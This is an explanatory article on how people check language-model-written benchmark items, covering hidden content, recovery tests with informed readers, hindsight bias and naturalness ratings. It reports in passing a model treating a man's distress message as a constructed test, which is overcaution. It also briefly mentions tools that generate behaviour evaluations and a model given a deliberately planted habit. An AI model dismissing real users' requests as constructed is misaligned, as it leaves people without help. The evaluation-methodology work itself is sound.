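# Human checks on benchmark items written by language models

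## What a generated test item is and how it can fail

Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are collections of test cases with a rule for scoring the responses. Each test case, or item, consists of the text the model receives and the key or rubric used to score its response. People used to write most items or take them from school and professional exams. Language models now write the text of many items, and these are called generated items.

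A generated item can look good and still be a poor test. The text may give the answer away, omit information needed to solve it, or read unlike anything a person would write. Some developers therefore have people read a sample of the items before trusting the scores. Most people want to know how the tested model will handle messages from real users, and it is much less clear how far a reader's approval of the items supports a claim about that.

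### A message about a twin brother

For *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote a message from a girl who watches her twin brother leave for school every morning. She doesn't say why she stays behind, but the reason is that she lives in Afghanistan, the only country that bars girls over twelve from secondary school. The ban has kept at least 1.4 million of them out since September 2021. The ban is the item's hidden content, meaning a fact, constraint or intention that an item implies without stating and that the tested model should infer.

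The benchmark has 400 such requests for help, each from a person whose options are closed off by a law, custom or physical circumstance. For every item, the authors first wrote down who is speaking, which constraints bind that person, and which missing condition, if restored, would most quickly give the person back their freedom. This record serves as the answer key. A second language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reads the tested model's response and grades it from 1 to 5 on several questions, including whether the response shows a grasp of the situation and whether the person could do what it recommends. A model that assumes an ordinary school system might kindly tell the girl to talk to a teacher about enrolling, but this wouldn't help her.

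The item leaves the constraint unstated because someone who has lived under a rule for years does not explain it before asking a question. Iranmanesh and colleagues draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxim of quantity holds that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

A natural input is text that a real person produced for their own purposes, not for a test. The girl's message is neither a natural input nor a generated item, because people invented it from published human rights reports and she corresponds to no actual child. Whether a text is natural and whether a model wrote it are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Comparing model-written with human-written test items does not show whether either kind resembles what users type outside a test.

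### Why developers let models do the writing

An early example of the practice is the dataset that Perez and colleagues released in 2022 with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. (A 2024 audit, *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, found quality problems in both its model-written and its human-written items.)

Researchers use models to write test items mainly to save time. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) argue that few good tests of model behaviour exist because they take researchers so long to make. Their tool uses models for most of the work, and Anthropic, the AI company that released it, presented it as a faster and more scalable way to generate evaluations. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as a tendency to endorse a user's delusions. A model works out what the description involves and invents scenarios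 that might bring the behaviour out. A model then plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the tested model, and a judge model scores the transcript. Each test item is therefore a whole simulated exchange. Gupta and colleagues devised and generated test suites for four behaviours within a few days.

Fixed test sets also quickly become too easy, leak into training data, and cost a lot to replace, as Zheng and Liu (2026) point out in *BenchBench*. Their pipeline produced 16,700 items in fields from medicine to mathematics, of which about 15,000 survived filtering. Few teams of human writers could produce that many, or do it again when the items leak.

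Developers may also use models to write items on subjects where suitable text is scarce. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) mentions fields where experts have written little as a natural use for such items. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of tests in Icelandic, describes developers who build benchmarks in languages they do not speak. Because human work is slow and costly, they use machine translation or questions that a model generates from sources such as Wikipedia.

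The girl's message is one of these cases. Firsthand accounts from people in her position are hard to collect, so somebody has to invent the text. But where developers can find little real text, the model's training data probably contains little too, so the model has the least to imitate in the cases where developers most want its help.

Many benchmarks now contain generated items. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Language models had generated at least some of the items in 31.2% of them, and 47.5% added synthetic examples to enlarge the set, though a simple program can also produce such examples. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, covers a later period and 14,767 papers that introduce or update a benchmark. The share with some model-generated material rose from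 15.6% in 2022 to 49.5% in 2024 and 52.5% in 2025, and was 51.3% for January to August 2026.

Wang's figures count any use of a model in making the test material. A language model also did the labelling, and Wang did not measure how accurate its labels are. The figures therefore support only a rough estimate that about half of new benchmarks involve a model in this way. Models have not replaced people, since 79% of the 2026 papers contained human-written or real-world material, often alongside generated material.

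### Four requirements

Iranmanesh and colleagues set four rules for an item with hidden content.

- Sufficiency: someone familiar with the situation can recover the hidden content from the text with reasonable effort.
- Naturalness: the text reads as something a person in that situation would write, and not as a riddle.
- Opacity: the text never states the hidden content outright.
- Absence of give-away words, which the authors call non-thematicity: the text avoids the words that name the situation, so that a model cannot solve the item by matching on them.

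A breach of sufficiency makes models look worse than they are, because they lose points for failing to guess. A breach of opacity makes them look better, because the item then tests only reading. Give-away words also inflate scores, but less noticeably. For example, a domestic worker in Riyadh might be unable to leave her employer because the kafala system ties her visa to him. Including the word "kafala" in her message would not explain her predicament, but any model that had read about kafala could produce the right associations without understanding her.

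The effect of unnatural text is harder to predict, because it could bias the result in either direction. In one message in the benchmark, a Tibetan man says that officers have stopped him at a checkpoint in Lhasa while his wife is in labour, and asks whether they take money. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied that the scenario looked constructed to make bribery seem reasonable. Kimi K2.6 allowed for the possibility that he was writing a story. Even though people had written this message with some care, neither response is good evidence of what the model would do if it believed the man was real.

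Sufficiency and opacity conflict, because every detail that helps a reader recover the hidden content also brings the text closer to stating it. If the girl wrote that the government had closed her school to girls, any reader would understand, but there would be nothing left to infer. If she wrote only that mornings make her sad, the text would be completely opaque, and even a reader from Kabul would have no better idea than anyone else what was wrong. The actual message works because it includes her twin brother. He is her age and lives in her house, so neither age nor distance from the school explains why he goes and she stays home, and the obvious remaining difference is that he is a boy.

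That lets a reader suspect a rule about girls. To name the rule, the reader has to know that such a rule exists somewhere and roughly whom it covers. The two requirements can both hold because the hidden content must follow from the text together with some background knowledge, but must not follow from the text alone. The person who checks such an item therefore has to be an informed reader, someone who has the background knowledge the item presupposes but has not been told the hidden content. A reader without that background may fail on a good item.

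The same goes for the tested model, so a wrong answer is ambiguous. The model may lack information about the ban, or it may have that information but fail to connect it with the twin brother. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the required knowledge separately whenever a benchmark depends on knowledge it isn't designed to measure. For the girl's message, that would mean asking the model directly which countries bar girls from secondary school.

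### An attempt to automate the writing

People wrote all 400 final items in HearsayBench, although Iranmanesh and colleagues had tried to automate the writing with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3. They used multi-step pipelines, adversarial generation, and prompts with worked examples. They judged the output by the four rules, and no set-up achieved the required balance.

The models failed in three ways. Some texts named the constraint outright. Others hid it so well that a reader from the region could not have inferred it. Both failures reflect the tension between opacity and sufficiency. The models also described the situation as a Western observer would, and could not write as a person for whom the constraint is normal.

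One of the paper's examples concerns a woman who underwent genital mutilation as a child. In the human-written message, she complains that urinating takes very long and hurts. She says her roommates think something is wrong with her, but back home in Somalia it was like this for all the girls. In the model's version, she recalls that her grandmother took her to a woman and that somebody held her down, and she asks whether what happened then is connected to her body now. Her question therefore already contains the diagnosis. According to the paper, a woman who grew up where the practice is universal would have no reason to link it to her symptoms.

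The example is persuasive, but the experiment behind it is limited. The paper reports no failure counts, so readers cannot tell whether one model-written text in ten was usable or none was. It prints only one other pair, about a student who cannot attend their father's burial because of a travel ban, and there the human-written message mentions the ban as openly as the model's does. The result is also specific to the models used. In the paper's test of 15 models on the finished benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.87 out of 5 for understanding the speaker's situation, and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 4.41. A model that understands these situations better might also write them better. Nobody has shown this, but the failure of two earlier models is only weak evidence against it.

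The only task left to a model was screening. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the human-written messages for breaches of opacity and for give-away words, which is easier than writing messages that avoid both. The authors wrote 441 messages to arrive at 400. People from the regions concerned judged sufficiency and naturalness in a survey that showed each reader the message alone first and its background only afterwards. That procedure works just as well for generated items, because it does not depend on who wrote the text.

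### From the item to the user

Even when a set of items meets all four requirements and a model scores well on it, the score may not mean what its users think it means. That depends on construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability or tendency that the test's authors say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for traits, such as personality, that they cannot observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains that construct validity matters for language models because users and policymakers care about whether a system can do mathematics rather than how it does on any one mathematics benchmark.

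*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adopts the view from educational testing that validity is a property of an inference from a score, not of the test itself. The inference combines the score with assumptions, and a stronger conclusion needs more of them. For items with hidden content, the inference goes from item to score, then to ability, then to behaviour on natural inputs.

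The step from item to score holds if the score reflects whether the model inferred the hidden content. The four requirements mainly support this step, which also depends on the grading. In HearsayBench, the judge model must first list what the exact words of the message support, with quotations, and only then reads the true background. This order protects a tested model from losing points over something the message could not have revealed. The judge grades harm against the full background, however, because bad advice can endanger a person whether or not the model could have inferred the danger.

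Inferring ability from a score starts with the assumption that the score estimates how the model would do on further items of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions for this: the items must be independent of the model, drawn independently from one distribution, and numerous enough. Even when these conditions hold, "the same kind" may be narrower than anyone intended, because for generated items it means whatever a particular model tends to write when given particular instructions. Gupta and colleagues found that the results depend on which model does the writing. In one experiment, they kept the scenarios and the judge fixed and changed only the model that played the user. They compared an ordinary model with one that had a deliberately planted habit of growing peppier as a conversation went on. The two models' average scores differed by about six points on a ten-point scale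 with most of the models playing the user, but by about one point with GPT-5 in that role.

Kearns suggests that, by the law of large numbers, many separate benchmarks together should give a better estimate of an ability than any one of them. This holds when their errors are independent. If a few models write a large share of all benchmarks, the errors caused by those models' shared habits will not average out. Wang raises much the same concern about tests that models help to build, take and grade.

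The last step, from ability to behaviour on natural inputs, is the one that checks on generated text leave most exposed. A little arithmetic shows why. Write S for a model's average score on the items in the test, G for the average it would get on everything the generator could produce under the same instructions, and N for the average it would get on natural inputs if somebody graded those by the same rubric. Then

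S − N = (S − G) + (G − N).

Adding more items shrinks S − G but does not change G − N, which depends on how generated text differs from real text and on how the model responds to the difference. A developer with 100,000 generated items may know G almost exactly and still know very little about N.

Gaps like G − N can be large even when people try hard to avoid them. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by imitating the way the original pictures were collected. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. Their ranking stayed the same, which suggests that developers may be able to use a benchmark to learn which of two models is better, but get a wrong estimate of how often either one fails. Whether rankings stay as stable between generated and natural text would have to be tested separately.

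A model that can infer hidden content may also fail to use it sensibly. All 15 models that Iranmanesh and colleagues tested scored higher on understanding the speaker's situation than on giving advice the speaker could follow, with an average drop of 24%. A benchmark that graded only the inference would not have detected this gap even on its own items, let alone with real users.

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that finding good evidence for each step separately is not enough. One study may support the first inference and another the second, but the second study may begin from a different system, population or outcome than the one where the first ended. A shared label tends to hide this mismatch. Two studies can both be about "legal tasks", or about "inferring what a user leaves unsaid", and have almost nothing in common. Reynolds's example of an inference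 that went beyond its evidence is legal research software, which vendors advertised as free of invented content based on how they had built it. A later evaluation found such content in more than 17% of queries.

Many benchmark papers don't supply this evidence. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, and 32.4% reported how people do on the same task. These percentages are rough, since reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. A human baseline is almost indispensable for a test with hidden content, because without one nobody knows whether the items are solvable. The review also gives 31.2% as the share of papers that compared their results with a more realistic setting, but most of those papers, 119 of them, were counted because the reviewers judged the benchmark to be realistic already.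 Only 23 compared their results with those from a more realistic setting, and 308 met neither condition.

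## Testing whether informed readers can recover the hidden content

Whoever wrote an item is a poor judge of whether it meets the sufficiency requirement, because they already know the answer. A developer can instead show informed readers only the text and ask them to state the hidden content. The recovery rate is the share of items for which readers state it correctly.

A high recovery rate shows that a model didn't fail because the text contained too little information, but only if the readers had no more help than the model. In published checks, they often had more.

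### The steps and their order

A recovery test runs as follows.

1. Choose informed readers who did not help to write the items.
2. Show each reader the text alone, in the form in which the tested model will receive it.
3. Ask what is going on, let the reader answer in their own words, and ask how confident they are.
4. Score the answer against the key.
5. Only then reveal the background, and ask any question that depends on it, such as whether a person in that situation would write this way.

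In an online survey, scoring may happen weeks after the reader finishes. This does no harm as long as readers can't change an answer once the background appears.

The developer needs to write down a scoring rule before the answers come in. Suppose a reader of the girl's message about her twin brother answers that her parents can afford school for only one child. The reader has identified the speaker but not the constraint, and anyone who believed this answer might tell her to apply for a scholarship. In a benchmark about constraints, that answer should count as a failure. Without a rule, a scorer with the key at hand can easily read the correct answer into a vague one such as "a girl who isn't free".

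The confidence rating helps separate readers who worked out the answer from those who guessed. It is most informative when the answer is wrong. A reader who is wrong and unsure probably found the text vague, and one more detail might fix the item. A reader who is wrong but certain has found another situation that fits the text, so the item may have a second defensible answer missing from the key.

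### Why the background comes last

If a developer first told readers about the ban on girls' schooling and then asked whether the girl's message conveys it, nearly everyone would probably say yes. Once readers know about the ban, the twin brother looks like an obvious clue, and they find it hard to remember that illness or lack of money could also have kept her at home. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

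Bayes' rule shows what goes wrong. Write T for the text and H for the hidden content. A reader who already knows H is really judging P(T | H), the chance that someone in that situation would write such a text. The test needs P(H | T), the chance that this is the situation given the text, and

P(H | T) = P(T | H) × P(H) / P(T).

In the bad version of the message, the girl writes only that mornings make her sad. A girl shut out of school might well write that, so P(T | H) is fairly high. But millions of other people might write it too, so P(T) is large and P(H | T) is tiny. Readers who knew about the ban could approve this text even though nobody could recover the hidden content from it.

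A word game shows how different the two judgements can be. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) uses it to test whether models can give a hint that insiders recognise and outsiders can't decode. The writer of the hint sees about a dozen words from one category and knows which is the secret. In one example, the secret is "hat" and the hint is "rabbit". Anyone who knows the secret thinks of a magician at once, but other readers have to work out "hat" from "rabbit".

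Avsian and Heck also had people judge hints from 117 of these games. People who knew the secret picked the right hint out of six 77.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% by guessing. People who didn't know it picked the right word out of twelve 44.6% of the time, compared with 8.3% by guessing. A standard correction for guessing, (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the accuracy and c is the chance rate, gives about 73% and 40%. The gap shows that recognising a connection can be much easier than finding it, but it doesn't measure hindsight in a survey, because the tasks differ and the game rewards hints that baffle outsiders.

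### The HearsayBench survey

Iranmanesh and colleagues followed this order when they checked HearsayBench. They recruited readers through university channels, mainly communities of international students. In a screening section, they asked about nationality and familiarity with the country's culture, law and institutions. They kept only people who lived in the region at the time or had lived there for much of recent years, and none of these readers was an author of the benchmark or a machine learning researcher. Fifty-seven readers from 37 countries completed the survey, each reading up to four messages from their own region.

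In the first stage, readers saw the message without its background. They typed an answer to a question about who they felt was speaking and "what emotional, legal, or physical states do they have". They also rated their confidence from 1 (a complete guess because the message was too vague) to 5 (absolutely certain).

The second stage revealed the real background and asked whether the message sounded like "something this specific person would actually write". There were four possible answers:

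- Highly authentic: the tone, details and question make sense for this person.
- Mostly authentic: plausible, though the phrasing feels slightly off.
- Forced: the situation is real, but the way the person talks about it feels constructed.
- Artificial: an outsider's idea of the situation, which a real person would not write.

Readers then rated their confidence again and could add notes.

The girl's message passed easily. Before seeing any background, a reader from Afghanistan identified her as "an Afghan girl who can't go to school under Taliban's law". This answer includes the speaker, her constraint and its source.

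In a first round of 80 messages, readers recovered the hidden content of 86.3%. Of the messages they rated for naturalness, they judged 89.7% natural. Over both rounds, they recovered the hidden content of 189 of 200 messages (94.5%).

Readers recovered 69 of the 80 messages in the first round (86.3%), so 11 failed. The total number of failures for both rounds is also 11. If the authors counted the same way throughout, readers must have recovered all 120 messages in the second round. The authors may have become better at writing messages, or the scoring may have become more generous. The paper does not explain the jump or identify who scored the free-text answers. For a developer who wants to know how a new set of items might do at the first attempt, 86.3% is the safer guide.

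Each message also had few readers. The 57 readers saw at most four messages each, for a maximum of 228 readings, so at least 172 of the 200 messages had only one reader. For most messages, "recovered" therefore means that one person found the hidden content.

Iranmanesh and colleagues describe the 200 messages as a random sample, but they could check a message only if they had a suitable reader for it. Their readers came from 37 countries, which don't include Saudi Arabia or Turkmenistan, where two of the paper's examples are set. Messages set there either went unchecked or went to a reader from another country.

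The correlation between recovery and naturalness was 0.33, so one judgement accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in the other (0.33² ≈ 0.11). Readers can easily solve a message that sounds like a riddle, for example, yet have no idea what is wrong when a message sounds natural. A developer who has measured recovery therefore still has to ask about naturalness.

### What the readers knew and the models didn't

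Readers knew from the survey's welcome text that the project was about stories of "geopolitical distress and invisible cultural struggles" that leave little trace online. Before consenting, they also learned that the material included bonded labour, sexual violence and captivity. Each reader then picked a country from a list and saw only messages from that region. The question about legal and physical states also hinted that the speaker might have a legal problem. The tested models received none of this information, only one message that could have come from anywhere.

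An example with invented numbers shows how much such cues could matter. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after reading equal the odds before reading multiplied by how much better the text fits this situation than the alternatives. Suppose the girl's message fits the school ban 20 times better than it fits other explanations. A model that has no idea where the message comes from might start with odds of 1 to 200 and would end with odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. A reader who expects a message about hardship in Afghanistan might start at 1 to 4 and would end at 5 to 1, or about 83%. Only the reader would give the right answer, even though the text multiplies the odds by 20 for both.

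For the girl's message the real difference is probably smaller, because only one country has such a ban. Other items depend more on the region. The message from the Tibetan man at the checkpoint names the Kyichu River, which runs through Lhasa, but DeepSeek-V4 placed him in Bhutan. A reader from China who sees only messages from China can't make that mistake, so success on this item doesn't show that the river's name was enough to locate him. By contrast, a missing cue about the region doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked whether a child was in France after she had mentioned her family in Kabul and the Persian kids at the metro.

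Background information can also strongly affect how models read a text. In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) had models interpret allegories of historical events and varied what the models knew about each story's author and reader. Gemini 2.5 Pro interpreted 73% of the stories correctly under the most helpful conditions, compared with 26% otherwise. Allegories are more cryptic than requests for help, so the effect on a benchmark like HearsayBench may well be smaller, but it would be rash to assume it is negligible.

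One easy way for a developer to make the comparison fairer is to run the tested models again with the same introduction and question that the readers got. If the models' scores rise sharply, part of the gap between readers and models came from the survey.

The other is to make the readers' cues less useful. Developers should keep the warning about distressing content, because readers need it to decide whether to take part, but they can mix in ordinary messages from the same region that contain no hidden constraint. If readers also find legal trouble in a message about a slow laptop, they have learned from the survey to look for it, and the recovery rate is too high.

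### Knowing a country and knowing a situation

A reader can live in a region without having experienced the situation an item describes. One item concerns a child in hereditary debt bondage at a brick kiln in Pakistan. A Pakistani reader who came to the survey through a university has almost certainly not lived that life, and may know about debt bondage from the same kind of report that Iranmanesh and colleagues used to write the message.

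The tested model has also only read about brick kilns, so a reader with second-hand knowledge is a reasonable comparison for measuring recovery. Second-hand knowledge is a bigger problem for the authenticity question, which asks how a particular person would write.

Residence can also make readers seem better informed than they are. People who belong to a country's majority may know little about the rules that bind a stateless family or a religious minority living nearby. A short quiz at the end of the survey would help identify these readers by asking about the relevant rules directly, as Bean and colleagues recommend doing for models. A reader who misses both the hidden content and the quiz question was not an informed reader for that item, so their failure to recover the content shouldn't count against the item.

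### Rating, choosing and recalling

Many developers check their items by showing people the answer and asking whether it follows from the text, without asking anyone to recover the hidden content.

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 390 items in which a user asks for the wrong thing because of a mistaken belief. In one example, a programmer sees an error about a missing module and asks for the package to be reinstalled, although it is already installed in a different Python environment. The tested model should infer the user's belief and a profile of the user, with details such as expertise and preferences. A language model wrote the beliefs, the requests and the conversations around them.

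Ruan and colleagues gave annotators the material that the tested models would see, together with the criteria for a correct answer. The annotators rated from 0 to 5 how far each criterion could reasonably be inferred from the context alone. Averaged over five aspects of quality, the ratings were between 4.26 and 4.38 in the four subject areas. The annotators were experts in language technology who had not seen the dataset before, but they read each criterion before rating it, so hindsight could have biased their ratings.

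The annotators gave average ratings of 3.93 to 4.19 out of 5 for whether the conversation fits the user's profile and lets a reader determine it. Yet no tested model scored above 56 out of 100 on the profile in any subject area, even with the whole ten-turn conversation. The models may be bad at this task, or the profiles may look inferable only to someone who has just read them. If Ruan and colleagues had asked people to write down the profile from the conversation alone, the recovery rate would help to decide between these explanations.

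Expert review has a similar weakness. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether AI agents meet requirements that users leave unstated, using 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. In one, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. For this to work well, the agent has to switch on mono audio and correct a balance setting that favours one ear.

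Models drafted these scenarios in a loop that made each one harder until a strong model failed it or the loop reached its limit. An author then revised each draft. Two independent experts both had to approve it, judging whether an agent could discover the requirements without arbitrary tricks, whether other users would share the expectation, and whether the pass conditions were objective. The experts had to read the pass conditions to judge them, so they knew what they were supposed to find.

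Another of Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's filters comes closer to a recovery test. They kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed with a full score. The passing model had not seen the hidden rules, so its success shows that the scenario can be solved without them. This is weaker evidence than a person's answer would be. A model might satisfy a requirement by default, for example by adjusting every setting that looks relevant. It might also share associations with the model that drafted the scenario that human users lack.

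The AirPods scenario also shows that a rule of "the text alone" can be too strict. Nothing in the user's request reveals the skewed balance, which the agent finds by inspecting the phone's settings, so a human reader would need access to those settings too.

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) applied a strict filter to much simpler items. Models wrote 3,600 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The hidden content is that Mary doesn't know about the mould. For each story, three crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test answered four questions about the story and its possible continuations. Gu and colleagues kept a story only if all three judged every aspect valid, which left 1,147 stories, under a third of the total.

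Judging validity is still easier than recovering the hidden content, but the difference matters less here than in BASIS. Mary either knows about the mould or she doesn't, so a reader can go wrong in few ways. When the hidden content is a law, a custom or a person's reason for asking, there are a great many possible answers, and a question that contains the right one removes most of the difficulty.

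Forced choice, in which readers pick from a set of answers, lies between rating and free recall. It is easy to score, and the chance rate is known. But readers see the right answer, and the developer has to think of the wrong ones. Suppose the options for the girl's message are illness, poverty, punishment and a law against girls' schooling. A reader who would never have thought of a law may choose it because such a specific option seems unlikely to be there by accident.

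Free recall, as in HearsayBench, is the most demanding of these designs and the hardest to score. A survey could ask an open question first and then offer a set of options. If readers get an item right only after seeing the options, they can recognise its hidden content but not recover it. Readers who rated such an item after being shown the hidden content would wrongly approve it.

### Readers who should fail

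If informed readers recover the hidden content, the text contains enough information for them to do so. But it may contain too much, so a developer also needs to test people or programs that should be unable to recover the content.

GPQA, a science test that Rein and colleagues released in 2023, is the best-known precedent for this kind of check. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average. With the correction for guessing, these scores become 53% and 12%.

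Excluding questions that the experts identified as flawed in retrospect raises their accuracy from 65% to 74%. Hindsight may have influenced those judgements, so the 65% figure is more reliable. GPQA Diamond is a harder subset of 198 questions, all of which both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

The same comparison works for hidden content, although the informed readers need to know the situation rather than hold a doctorate. The uninformed readers would speak the language well but lack the relevant background. Each combination of the two groups' results suggests something different about the item.

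| Informed readers | Uninformed readers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed | Fail | The item works as intended |
| Succeed | Succeed | The text states too much, or the background is common knowledge |
| Fail | Fail | The text contains too little |
| Fail | Succeed | The author wrote an outsider's idea of the situation |

When both groups succeed, the developer has to find out whether the uninformed readers already knew the hidden content or got it from the text. Many people far from Afghanistan have heard of the ban on girls' schooling, so they could name it even if the girl's message didn't state it. The quiz about background knowledge can again identify which readers had never heard of the ban. If those readers still named it, the message must have revealed it.

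The last row describes a real risk for generated items. The model-written drafts for HearsayBench had a Western observer's point of view, and readers who share it might decode such a text more easily than people who live in the region would.

Iranmanesh and colleagues report no test with uninformed readers. Their evidence that the messages are opaque is screening by a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A better test would have shown each reader two messages from the reader's own region and two from a distant one, which would have provided an uninformed group without recruiting anyone new.

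A keyword-only baseline takes even less effort. The developer removes the grammar from a text, shuffles the remaining content words, and asks a model to name the situation. The girl's message might become "brother, leaves, morning, school, twin, watch". This list doesn't show who goes to school and who stays at home. If a model still answers that the speaker is an Afghan girl, then "brother" and "school" were enough, and a correct answer to the full message is no evidence that the model used the contrast between the twins.

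Gu and colleagues designed their stories with this danger in mind. Earlier tests often contained phrases such as "notices" or "does not notice", which a model could match without understanding the scene, so SimpleToM avoids words for seeing and believing. But every story has a character who is unaware of something, so the right answer to "is she aware of it?" is always no. Many leading models scored above 95% on that question, and Gu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the stories are implicit but easy to understand. The score alone can't confirm that, because a program that ignored the stories and always answered no would score 100%. The crowdworkers' judgements are better evidence, and so are the same models' much lower scores on the harder questions about what the character will do next.

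Developers can also check the test with texts whose results they can predict. Avsian and Heck did this in their word game by adding hints that were obviously too revealing or useless. They used language models as the outsiders, and on a scale from 0 to 100 for how much a hint reveals to an outsider, a synonym of the secret word scored 71 and a random word about 8. For the girl's message, the revealing version would mention that the government closed her school, and the useless version would leave out the twin brother. Recovery should be near 100% for the revealing version, even among uninformed readers, and should fall sharply for the useless one. If it doesn't, informed readers are getting the answer from something other than the clue the author thought decisive.

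### When careful readers disagree

A recovery test assumes that each item has a right answer. Sensible people will draw different conclusions from some texts, and better screening will not change that.

For *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 short messages from a user to a chatbot, each with an unstated purpose, which was to get information, get guidance on what to do, or express a feeling. Given brief definitions of these purposes, 51 annotators assigned one to each message. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.414, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement varied widely between messages. All 51 annotators chose the same purpose for at least one message, while the most popular choice for another got only 22 votes.

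Some of this disagreement probably came from the question rather than the messages. Hota and Jokinen had a rule for mixed cases, to ask what a cooperative assistant should address first, but they didn't give it to the annotators. Under their rules, "Why does this always happen to me?" expresses a feeling unless the user clearly wants a technical explanation. Annotators without those rules could reasonably have labeled it either way. A developer who finds low agreement should therefore check the instructions before blaming the items.

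The study also shows that agreement differs from recovery. Hota and Jokinen scored models against the annotators' most popular answer, and GPT-4o matched it on 26 of 30 messages. But readers can all agree on a purpose that the author never had in mind. And on the message where the most popular answer got 22 of 51 votes, a model that chose another purpose would be marked wrong, as would 29 of the annotators. For such an item it makes more sense to accept several answers, or to compare the model with the whole spread of human answers, as Hota and Jokinen also did. They caution that their results don't validate the categories for naturally occurring messages, because they wrote the 30 messages to fit the categories.

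A rating of inferability asks people whether a text supports an inference, and this is the judgement they disagree about most. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, had two models list what follows from 30 short texts, and collected judgements from 280 people. For texts about social situations, an average of 83.2% of people sided with the majority when they sorted statements into factual, deducible and wrong, but only 65.1% did when they reviewed the models' decisions to reject an inference as unsupported. For shorter, more factual texts the difference was small, at 79.9% and 77.6%.

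People also inferred many things that the models had not listed. For a typical social text, Mistral Large 2 produced 9 statements and the annotators proposed 13 more. Free-text answers are therefore hard to score, since a reader may give many sound inferences but omit the one in the answer key because it seemed too obvious to mention. A more specific question would prevent this, but it would also steer readers towards the answer, as HearsayBench's question about legal states may have done. One solution is to ask an open question first and then a neutral one, such as what the person could not easily do.

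The results of De Santis and colleagues suggest that letting a model decide whether an item contains enough information would discard good items. On the social texts, Mistral Large 2 rejected 22.5% of the candidate statements as wrong, while the majority of people rejected 7.0%. People considered about four fifths of the statements the model rejected to be reasonable deductions. Both models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may judge more as people do. To find out, a developer can compare the judgements of a model and a group of informed readers on the same sample of items before relying on the model for the rest.

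## Asking people how natural an item sounds

Developers check the naturalness requirement by asking people to rate how natural each text sounds. The question is often vague, so two people who give the same score may have judged different things.

### Four questions in one word

In a made-up example item, a retired fisherman dictates a question to a chatbot on his phone. His wife, who used to deal with the post, has died. The hidden content is that he never learned to read.

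A researcher writes version A: "My late wife always handled our correspondence. On Tuesday a letter arrived with a red stripe across the top. What does a red stripe usually signify?" A language model writes version B: "my wife used to do the letters one came tuesday with a red stripe on top what is that".

| Question | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text fluent? | Yes | No |
| Is the situation plausible? | Yes | Yes |
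| Would this author write it this way? | No | Yes |
| Did a person write it? | Yes | No |

The answer about plausibility can change too. If the letter in version B "says final notice on top", the situation no longer makes sense, because the man couldn't have read those words.

A rater asked only how natural version A sounds might give it a 5 for its grammar, or a 2 because this man would never say "signify". For an item with hidden content, the second and third questions matter most. Fluency can even count against an item, because real users often type carelessly. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) looked at messages in WildChat, a public log of real conversations with chatbots, and found that about 27% began with a lower-case letter and 55% had no final punctuation mark. In two widely used sets of synthetic conversations, the figures were 0.5% and 3%.

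As for who wrote the text, the developer already knows. Asking raters only reveals whether they can tell.

Researchers often merge these questions. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) points out that evaluators often have to rate a text's overall quality, naturalness or "humanlikeness" and decide for themselves what the term means. Even when the questions are specific, the answer to one can influence the answer to another. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of disinformation, participants recognised 58.6% of machine-written fake texts as machine-written, but only 44.6% of the truthful ones. They may have assumed that a text that sounded true had a human author, although the fake texts may also have differed in style.

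Separate questions at least let a developer see such effects. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) gave participants one slider for whether a person or a machine had written a news text and another for whether the news was legitimate or fake.

### Rating one text or choosing between two

A rating scale records how natural a text seems, but people use scales differently. Loth and colleagues found two groups among their participants, one that gave low trust scores to nearly everything and one that gave high scores. An average therefore depends partly on how many people from each group took part.

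A forced choice avoids this problem. Raters see a generated message and a real one side by side and have to pick the more natural one, so strict and lenient raters both pick exactly one. (The share of pairs in which raters pick the generated message is called the realism win rate.) But the developer needs a suitable real message for every item, and the message raters pick may still be poor.

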